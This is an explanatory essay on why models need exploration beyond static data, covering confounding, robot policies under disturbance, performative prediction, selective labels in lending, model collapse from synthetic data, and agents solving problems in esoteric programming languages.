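Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. The doctors can tell which are which, but the records do not show it. The doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

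| | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 95% | 90% |
| All patients in the records | 54.5% | 84% |
| If every patient received the same treatment | 72.5% | 60% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records, the patients who received it were much more likely to die. A model that learns from these records would stop prescribing it. Statisticians call this confounding. More records of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion. Choosing treatments at random for some patients would reveal the drug's true effect.

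A policy can also make wrong predictions by treating its own actions as evidence. Suppose an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a key is recorded always opening the correct one. A robot trained to imitate the expert, but not told where the key is, opens each box half the time. In the recordings, the key is always in the box the expert opens, so the robot's model predicts that the key is in whichever box the robot opens. The chance is only 50%, because the robot, unlike the expert, chose without knowing where the key was. If the box is empty, the robot has no example of what to do next. Recordings of people who don't know where the key is would help, because they would show how to search for it.

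*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem on four simulated and two real tasks. Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images, but human demonstrators also remember what they have just done. Such policies often work best when they predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before checking the camera again. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound.

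To test this in simulation, the researchers replaced the demonstrators with programs that chose actions from the current situation alone. Policies trained on these demonstrations worked best when they checked the camera after every action. Measures against compounding error, including a variant of DAgger, made much less difference than changing the demonstrators on the one task where the researchers compared the two. Giving the policies a long enough history also removed the advantage of acting without checking the camera each time.

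These experiments are good evidence that missing information, and not just compounding error, affects how robots fail. They do not show that compounding error is unimportant in general, because they mainly measured how often a policy should check the camera. An earlier study found that acting without looking still helped on one task when the expert used only the current situation. Zeng and colleagues suggest this happened because the earlier study had a small training set or an unreliable expert.

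### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Current robot policies do very well in familiar conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 of them on eight simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It introduced some changes before the robot started and others during execution, such as moving the target object, blocking the robot's path or disrupting the camera. The table shows the average success rates (%) of six policies for each kind of change.

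| Policy | No change | Change before the start | Change during execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

Over all 17 policies, changes during execution lowered success by an average of 26.5 points. Because the researchers caused these changes, the drop measures how well a policy copes once it is off course, not how often its own mistakes take it there. Changes before the start lowered success by more on average, but the two kinds of change are not equally difficult, so this does not mean that changes during execution are easier to handle.

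Some policies seemed to repeat a memorised movement. They reached for the target's usual position after it had moved, and carried out the grasp even when the target was gone. In one test, the researchers moved the target while OpenVLA-OFT was carrying out the task, then gave the model either live images or a frozen image from before the move. It succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and in none with the frozen image, so up-to-date information helped it little.

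Checking the camera more often did not reliably help either. Over five kinds of change, average success was 21.6% when policies carried out their whole predicted sequence of actions before checking again, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered success by 17 to 41 points for all five policies tested. Pausing raised it by 19 to 28 points for four of them, perhaps because some disturbances are temporary.

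Training on examples of such changes can help a lot. The researchers trained π0.5 further on ten recordings of each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change. On other tasks with the same kinds of change, its average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from blocked paths, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. For changes in the camera's calibration, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Extra training of any kind might explain the smaller gains, but probably not the gain for blocked paths. However, the researchers had to know which changes to prepare for.

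Developers have also begun to train robots on data from the robots' own attempts. *π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a policy that learns from demonstrations, its own runs and corrections people make while it works. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Because the method combines several kinds of data with feedback on success, these figures don't show how much each part contributed.

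Corrections still require people to watch the robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that improve a shared policy from their own runs, without new demonstrations or corrections. The robots record how each run turned out. This is easier than asking an expert but less informative, because a failed run does not show what the right action would have been.

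## Why can learning from a model's own use make it narrower?

A fleet of robots that learns from its own runs collects new data every day from where it works. But what goes into that data depends on what the robots choose to do. A robot that always picks up mugs by the handle records nothing about picking them up by the rim.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "online collection" for gathering new training data from a model's own interactions. This keeps the data current, but it is not by itself exploration, because it does not target what the model doesn't know. With offline collection, such as a web crawl, developers can target known weaknesses.

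### How an assistant gets stuck on one shop

Online collection can create what Jiang and colleagues call the bootstrap problem, a loop in which a model's predictions shape its data and the data reinforce the model's errors. In their example, a virtual assistant that shops for its users finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often. Its developers use recordings of the pages it visits to refine the simulated web they train it on. The assistant gets better at using Amazon, earns higher rewards there, and eventually visits no other site, even if other sites have much better deals.

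Bad luck alone can start such a loop. Suppose shop A satisfies the user in 60% of purchases and shop B in 80%. The assistant tries each shop twice, then always chooses the one with the best record so far. B has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of failing both trials, which would leave its record at 0%. Once A has had a single success, its record will always be higher than that, so the assistant will never return to B. After 10,000 purchases, the assistant's estimate of A's success rate will be accurate to within about one percentage point, but its estimate of B's will still be based on only two purchases.

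The full risk is higher than 4%, because B succeeds in exactly one of its two trials 32% of the time, and the resulting 50% record can also stay below A's permanently.

The assistant can solve this problem by choosing a shop at random in 5% of purchases. Half of those choices go to B, so B gets another trial about every 40 purchases. After six more trials, or about 240 purchases, B will on average have 4.8 successes in eight, which matches A's recorded success rate. Once B is in the lead, the assistant chooses A in only 2.5% of purchases, so it succeeds 79.5% of the time instead of 60%.

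Choosing at random only helps with shops the assistant already has on its list. If it picks between A and B, it will never find shop C. Similarly, exploring a fixed simulator can't reveal anything the simulator leaves out.

### When a model changes its own data

The assistant's choices affect which shops it learns about, but not how good the shops are. Other models make predictions that change the outcomes themselves, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls performative predictions. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank may see this as ordinary drift, but if it retrains its model in response, it changes the data again.

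Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model with parameters θ* is stable if it already has the lowest possible loss on its own data, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ* = the θ that minimises the expected loss on D(θ*)

A model is optimal if its loss on the data its own use produces is lower than any other model's loss on the data that other model would produce. A model can fit its own data better than any other model would and still be far from optimal.

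Suppose a bank gives all its customers the same estimated risk of default, θ, and sets its interest rate accordingly. The actual default rate is 10% + 0.5θ. If the bank starts with an estimate of 10%, then 15% of customers default. It raises its estimate to 15%, and 17.5% default. Its next estimates are 17.5% and 18.75%, and they keep rising toward 20%.

When the bank estimates a 20% risk of default, exactly 20% of customers default, so it has no reason to change the estimate. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the mean squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank had estimated 0% and charged interest to match, only 10% of customers would have defaulted, and the mean squared error would have been 0.10. Compared with the 0% estimate, the stable estimate doubles the number of defaults and makes them harder to predict.

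Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data distribution moves, measured by optimal transport, for each unit of change in the parameters. The loss has to curve upwards everywhere, and γ is its smallest curvature. β is the most the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the gap to 20% halves with each round.

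Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples works like a traffic forecast. Drivers crowd onto a road that is forecast to be clear and avoid one that is forecast to be jammed, so either forecast turns out wrong. A model retrained each day on the previous day's traffic would alternate between the two forecasts forever.

The theorem does not directly cover neural networks, because their loss does not curve upwards everywhere as a function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to them by modelling the data as dependent on a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

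When people react only weakly to a model, a stable point is close to the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. When people react more strongly, this bound can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point has the highest loss of any model, when each model is measured on the data its use produces. The paper shows that this can happen even under the conditions in which retraining converges.

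Jiang and colleagues also object that a model learns nothing new at a stable point. That matters for an assistant that is supposed to keep gaining skills, but a bank may welcome a model that no longer needs retraining, as long as the model is good.

### Learning only from approved applicants

A bank's lending decisions also determine which outcomes it learns, because only approved applicants can repay or default. This is called the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, since an employer learns how well candidates work only by hiring them. Outcomes can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the US lender LendingClub, which rejected 337,277 of the 390,644 applications it received in the study's 2012 sample, or 86%.

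*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data on what such records leave out. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% among the 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the usual way.

The random approvals led to about 1,300 bad loans, whereas the same number of ordinary approvals would have led to about 770. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes this as an unavoidable dilemma for lenders, who can either use clients to improve their risk estimates or treat them according to their existing estimates.

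Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrains on its own approvals. In each of 500 rounds, the lender approved the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, learned whether they repaid, and retrained its model on all the approvals so far. The model's estimated bad-loan rate was about 1.4% using data from accepted applicants, but about 21% when tested on a representative sample of applicants. If the lender had known every applicant's outcome, the rate would have been about 6 percentage points lower on average.

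In this simulation, the model still improved slowly from round to round as the records accumulated. But selective labels kept it performing worse than a model trained on everyone, and caused a great deal of false confidence.

Lenders can try to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. On Monedo's data, a model trained only on accepted applicants had a bad-loan rate of 23.9%. Assuming that all rejected applicants would have defaulted raised the rate to 31.4%, while using importance weights instead lowered it to 23.5%. Weights cannot help with kinds of applicant the lender has never accepted. A method proposed in the same study lowered the rate to 22.1%. It adds rejected applicants to the training data only if they differ moderately from accepted ones and a simple model is confident about their outcome.

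In theory, selective labels can do much more damage. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a case in which every applicant would repay. One type makes up 10% of applicants and another type 90%, and the model has a single adjustable number that raises one type's score by lowering the other's. Training on everyone would set this number to zero, and the bank would approve all applicants. But if the first model favours the smaller type even slightly, the bank approves only that type. Because they all repay, retraining pushes the number to its maximum, which lowers the larger type's scores further, and the bank keeps rejecting 90% of applicants. The model is artificially crude, but applicants in the example don't change their behaviour in response to it, so selective labels are enough to cause the failure.

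Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that assumes similar applicants repay at similar rates. Suppose 70% of one accepted group repay, and the rate for a slightly different group that the bank rejects can differ by at most 5 points. The rejected group's rate must then be between 65% and 75%, and the bank can train its model to do well even in the worst case within that range. In a simulation based on US credit scores, this approach performed almost as well as a model trained on every label. Adding data from earlier models' approvals narrowed the ranges to an average width of about 8 percentage points and brought performance even closer to that model's. Another method, which reused earlier data without such ranges, performed almost the same as training only on accepted applicants.

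This remedy requires the bank to know how quickly repayment rates can change between groups, which it cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from a small set of applicants accepted at random, so the bank still needs a little exploration.

### Training on text that models wrote

A language model can influence its successors even if its developers record nothing, because people publish its text on the web and later crawls collect it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the decline that can follow "model collapse". Models first lose rare cases, and later their output loses most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data.

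Rare cases would disappear even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose each new model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output, and each sample is the same size as the original dataset. A phrase that occurs once in the original has about a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, no later model can recover it, because none of them is trained on the original. The table gives the probability that a phrase has disappeared, assuming that each copy independently produces one copy on average in the next generation.

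| Copies in the original data | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Real models also add errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text, and later models scored 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some passages that the first model would never have produced.

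The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so this method may have caused some of the narrowing. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that most earlier experiments were unrealistic because each generation's data replaced everything before it, whereas new text on the web is added to the old. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. The error on test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones.

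A model that estimates a single average shows why. Each new sample introduces a random error of about the same size. If samples replace each other, these errors add up, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times its original value. If samples accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/n of the data in generation n, so it adds only 1/n² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

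which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear models.

The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the old stories were discarded and replaced with a larger generated dataset each time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the first dataset, not the value of human writing.

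In a test on photographs of faces, the error of models trained on accumulated data still rose slowly, even though that data included the original photographs. The models' pictures kept the main differences between people but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

A year later, some of the same researchers reviewed the dispute in *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) and found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under some definitions, any loss of performance counts as collapse, while under others the error has to grow without limit. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

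Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely as long as the training data still include real data. They calculate that the number of generations of repeated resampling needed to reduce a dataset to a single repeated item is roughly proportional to the dataset's size. For a dataset as large as the web, that would take trillions of models. But they do expect models to lose rare data, often to the harm of minority groups, and they consider it unclear how much will be lost and how quickly. As the table above shows, a phrase with one copy will probably be gone within a few generations, long before common text is affected.

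Later work mostly agrees about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data (data generated by other models) and reports that accumulating real data reduces it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continuing to use real human text the standard precaution.

Papers disagree about the effect of mixing synthetic data with real data. According to the 2026 review, even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data that was up to half synthetic. It found that modest shares work well and that larger models tolerate more.

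Different definitions of collapse may explain part of this. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model with stable error can still count as collapsed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging collapse by an average over many training runs, since developers can afford only one. In its experiments on recursive training, the final model's output lost all variety in nearly every run.

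Training on old text preserves the rare cases it contains, but old text doesn't cover later events. For those, developers need new human writing, which they have to separate from a growing amount of generated text. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study this problem mathematically and find that data cleaning, watermarks and output filters can each help, but fail under some conditions. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), a language model's answers also lose variety when it retrieves documents it wrote itself.

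## Can a large enough dataset replace exploration?

Much of what people write records what they learned by trying things. A chemistry paper reports which reaction worked, and a post on a programming forum explains which fix removed a bug after two others failed. A model trained on such text learns from other people's exploration, so a large enough dataset might make further exploration unnecessary.

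Whether a large enough dataset can replace exploration depends on what the model needs to know. The data should prepare it for the kinds of situations it will meet (coverage) and still be up to date (currency). A model that acts also needs to know the effects of its actions, including actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Exploration paid for in advance

Yiding Jiang (2025) argues in *The Era of Exploration* that pretraining is in effect a large upfront "exploration tax". Developers usually pretrain a language model on text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. If no attempt succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce.

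Suppose a problem has a single correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 40,000. A model that chooses at random has about a 1 in 10⁹² chance of writing the answer. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 80% succeeds in about 12 of every 1,000 attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%).

Yiding Jiang also cites a theoretical limit for simple tasks in which every situation and action fits in a table. Without prior knowledge, the number of practice runs a learner needs grows at least in proportion to

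S · A · H² / ε²

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the length of a run, and ε how far the result may fall short of the best possible. For a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a separate situation, and there are 1.6 billion beginnings of just two tokens.

This argument would explain why small models reason much better after training on the written reasoning of larger ones. They have the capacity to reason but rarely find good solutions themselves, so the training gives them the results of the larger model's exploration. This is an interpretation of known results, and Yiding Jiang does not test it against alternatives.

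He also points out that pretraining limits what a model will try. If the model gives five of the 20 correct tokens a probability of only 0.1% each, its chance of writing the answer falls to about 1 in 28 quadrillion. The model can therefore miss unusual solutions unless it explores in some better way than sampling its usual answers.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Recordings can mislead a model about the effects of actions, as in the example of the hospital whose doctors gave a drug mainly to severely ill patients. But some recordings contain experiments, and the results of a randomised trial are just as informative to someone who only reads about it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network could learn from recorded experiments how to run its own:

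1. Each task has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The links and their strengths change from task to task.
2. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes what else changes. The task then names one variable, and the expert makes the change that will raise it most.
3. The network learns to imitate the expert from recordings alone. In the training tasks, D never affects E, even indirectly.
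4. In the test, the network acts for itself in tasks where E depends most strongly on a path through D.

The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever setting had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It used its own experiments to find a link that was absent from all its training data.

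A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment once on each of those five and on none of the others, even when the five were a combination it had never seen.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by changing one feature of an object and then choosing an object. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could still solve tasks that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well on the first two features, so the result is better evidence that the model could do this than that it usually would.

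In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents that learned Atari games from another agent's play did badly. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues' expert deliberately tried every relevant variable, and their network never had to train on the same recording twice. The Atari agents learned from recordings of a player that mostly chose the moves it already preferred, and they had to estimate the value of moves they had rarely seen.

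Passive data can therefore teach a model how to explore, provided that whoever produced the data explored systematically. But the model still has to explore later. In further tests, the network had to run experiments in each new task because observing the variables was not enough. The tasks were also small and had no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect models trained by acting to generally learn more robust strategies.

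### Why varied data makes image models more robust

The best evidence that passive data can provide coverage comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on data from a different source. Models that were more accurate on the held-out data were usually more accurate on the other data too. The results lay close to a straight line once the scales were stretched near 0% and 100%. The table shows how much of the variation between models that line explained.

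| Training data | New data | Variation explained | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A re-creation of the dataset | 99.7% | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation of the dataset | 99.6% | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 98.4% | 162 |
| Camera-trap photographs (pretrained models) | New cameras | 88.1% | 66 |
| Camera-trap photographs (no pretraining) | New cameras | 53.6% | 63 |

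The pattern means that when models become more accurate on the original data, they often become more accurate under new conditions too. But accuracy on the new data can still be much lower all along the line, and more data of the same kind does not lift a model above it. When Miller and colleagues varied the size of a random sample of the training data, the models moved up or down the line but stayed on it.

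This gives researchers a fairer measure of robustness. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy the line predicts for it. Suppose ordinary ImageNet models with 75% accuracy on the original test set score 63% on the re-created one. A model that also has 75% accuracy on the original but scores 69% on the new test has an effective robustness of 6 points.

CLIP, the caption-matching model, was one of the first to rise well above the line. Its accuracy fell by only about 6 points on the re-created ImageNet. Because CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing,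 and the loss function.

To test whether captions make a model more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. The captions made the model no more robust. On a different collection of 15 million captioned images, they matched CLIP's accuracy without a language model by searching the captions for class names and using those as labels. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness. They conclude that the main cause was the variety of the images. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied images from the web without labelling them consistently.

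CLIP is strong evidence that passive collection can fix some blindspots, since its developers did not have to find out where older models failed and look for images of those cases. But the improvement came from choosing a more varied source, and Yiding Jiang counts such choices as exploration in the broad sense because they determine what a model can learn about.

### Where the pattern breaks down

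Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in slides of breast tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The pattern was also weak for some kinds of artificial damage to images, such as random noise.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models with higher accuracy on data like their training data did worse on data from a different distribution. In such cases, developers who choose the model that scores highest on the first measure will miss the most robust one.

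*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produces such a reversal with handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. Models that were more accurate on data like the training set were less accurate on shifted data. This happened when some training labels were wrong and the models were trained until they fitted even those. With correct labels, or when training stopped early, models that did better on one kind of data also did better on the other.

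Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some examples falls. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on nine tenths of the new examples and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 76%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which better models do worse. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the most accurate ones tended to get wrong. Selecting examples this way could produce such groups by chance, so it matters that the groups they found were coherent in meaning and that they set aside examples that were simply hard.

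A varied dataset can therefore make a model more robust on average without fixing a blindspot that affects a minority of cases, and can even make that blindspot worse.

### Simple problems in unusual programming languages

*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari et al., 2025) argues that training on passive data limits a model's ability to reason. Most text gives the answer to a problem without the steps that led to it, so a model can learn superficial patterns instead of a method that works on other problems.

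To test this, they gave six language models easy tasks in two deliberately odd programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Befunge program can run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. The prompts contained each language's full rules and worked examples. The models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. In Befunge, nearly all the successes came from printing two-letter words, and no model scored above 2% on calculating factorials or Fibonacci numbers. In Brainfuck, OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, did far better than the other five models, which averaged about 3% over all the tests. o1 scored 95% on copying a string, but only 1% on sorting five items.

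Models from early 2026 still did badly on a similar test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 short problems in five unusual programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the unusual languages. Giving the models three worked examples raised their scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

The results were very different when the models could work as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could write files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

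| Language | Public code repositories | Single attempt, no examples | Best prompting method | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has over 680,000 repositories by the same count. The scarcity of training data therefore did not prevent GPT-5.4 from solving these problems, but it did prevent it from solving them without extensive trial and error. (Even the best prompting method allowed only five rounds of feedback.)

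The strongest agents often avoided writing the unusual language directly, which partly turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed every test. When the researchers prohibited this method, Opus 4.6's Brainfuck score fell from 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29.

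Access to the tools alone was not enough. Across the four languages, Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25% and Kimi K2.5 only 11%. A written description of the successful strategy barely helped weaker models. With a library of Python code for building generators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, but Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 instead of 4. More test runs also mainly helped the stronger models. These results fit Yiding Jiang's argument that a model needs good prior knowledge before exploration becomes productive.

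Han and colleagues also tested whether that prior knowledge restricts later learning, using Go on a small 9×9 board. One program learned by reinforcement learning from scratch. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from what they had learned, as is common for language models. The program that started from scratch won 66% of its games against the one with a mild penalty and 92% against the one with a strict penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could end up equally good. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that keeping a program close to human play weakens it than that imitating humans first does lasting harm.

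Starting from scratch is also much harder in language than in Go, because random text almost never solves a problem. Han and colleagues propose training first on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, but they do not show that the skills carry over to language.

### What has changed since 2022

When Minqi Jiang and colleagues described training on static data as unavoidably brittle, they could cite models whose abilities came mostly from such data. Leading models now also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, and they run code, search the web and correct mistakes while they work. "Generality without exploration" therefore describes at most the first stage, training on static data.

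The success of these models is therefore weak evidence that a large dataset is enough, because their developers added exploration to it. It is also weak evidence that exploration alone is enough, since nearly all of them start from human text. Comparing GPT-5.4 with and without tools is more informative, because the model stays the same and only its opportunity to try things changes. However, this comparison measures the effect of exploration during use, not how much reinforcement learning contributed beforehand.

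### Facts that nobody has written down yet

A dataset can't include events that happened after it was collected, however large it is. A crawl that ended in June would not contain the result of a November election even if it were a thousand times larger. More data might improve a forecast, but if two candidates are equally likely to win given everything known in June, even a perfect forecaster will be right only half the time. To learn the result, the model needs newer text or a search tool, and both depend on somebody having observed the outcome.

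Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend this argument from news to knowledge in general. They hold that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot take AI beyond them in important fields, because new theorems and scientific discoveries are not in the data. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing predictions against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore expect most future progress to come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

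Silver and Sutton's history of physics is persuasive, because no amount of reasoning about ancient texts would have supplied the measurements that overturned the theories in them. But not every discovery requires new observations. A theorem follows from axioms that are already in the training data, so a model can discover it by reasoning, though it may need an enormous search. Their own example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

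Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to take the idea further. It uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. If this works for general tasks, it would be evidence against Yiding Jiang's view that pretraining is necessary in practice.

### Proofs and robots

Models can sometimes solve problems that go beyond their data. Silver and Sutton point out that in 2024 AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The contest sets new problems every year, so AlphaProof could not have copied its solutions from the human proofs it started with.

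But mathematics is unusually well suited to search because the rules never change, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a checker can identify the one attempt that works. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once. A model that approved loans or steered a car with the same reliability would be wrong 99% of the time, and each error would have consequences.

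Even in mathematics, success is uneven. Sharma and Chopra cite *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, a January 2026 study in which Feng, Trinh and colleagues tried Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open. The model solved five, apparently for the first time, and found existing solutions to eight others in the literature. The proofs are strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what is in their data, but we can learn little from them about how often a model fails at everyday tasks that nobody can check automatically.

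Robots are at the other extreme, because their attempts are slow and can break things. Many developers expect that larger models and more recordings will eventually make robots as general as language models. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (2026), the text of a talk, accepts that pretraining gives robots a strong start but argues that static data won't be enough. A different drawer handle or gripper can turn a familiar task into a new one, and a recording made with one robot may not apply to another with a different body. Nobody knows how many recordings would cover such differences, which is a good reason to doubt that scale will solve the problem, though it doesn't rule it out.

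A small amount of the right data can matter more than scale. Suppose a robot fails whenever something blocks its path. Thousands more recordings of clear paths would not show it how to get around an obstacle, while a few recordings of blocked paths might. But its developers wouldn't know to collect those until they found out what the robot could not handle.

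## How does training that seeks out its own data work, and what has it achieved?

Jiang and colleagues propose that training should continually search for a model's weaknesses, such as the robot's trouble with obstacles. An inner loop would train the model on the data it has, and an outer loop would look for situations the model handles badly and gather new data from them.

For their virtual assistant, this would work roughly as follows:

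1. Train a first version on recorded conversations and in a simulated web.
2. Release it, and save the interactions it handled badly, such as those in which users ignored what it offered.
3. Look for patterns in the failures, such as websites where it often gets lost, and collect data on them. People can take over when the assistant is unsure, and a crawler can fetch videos that show how to use a site.
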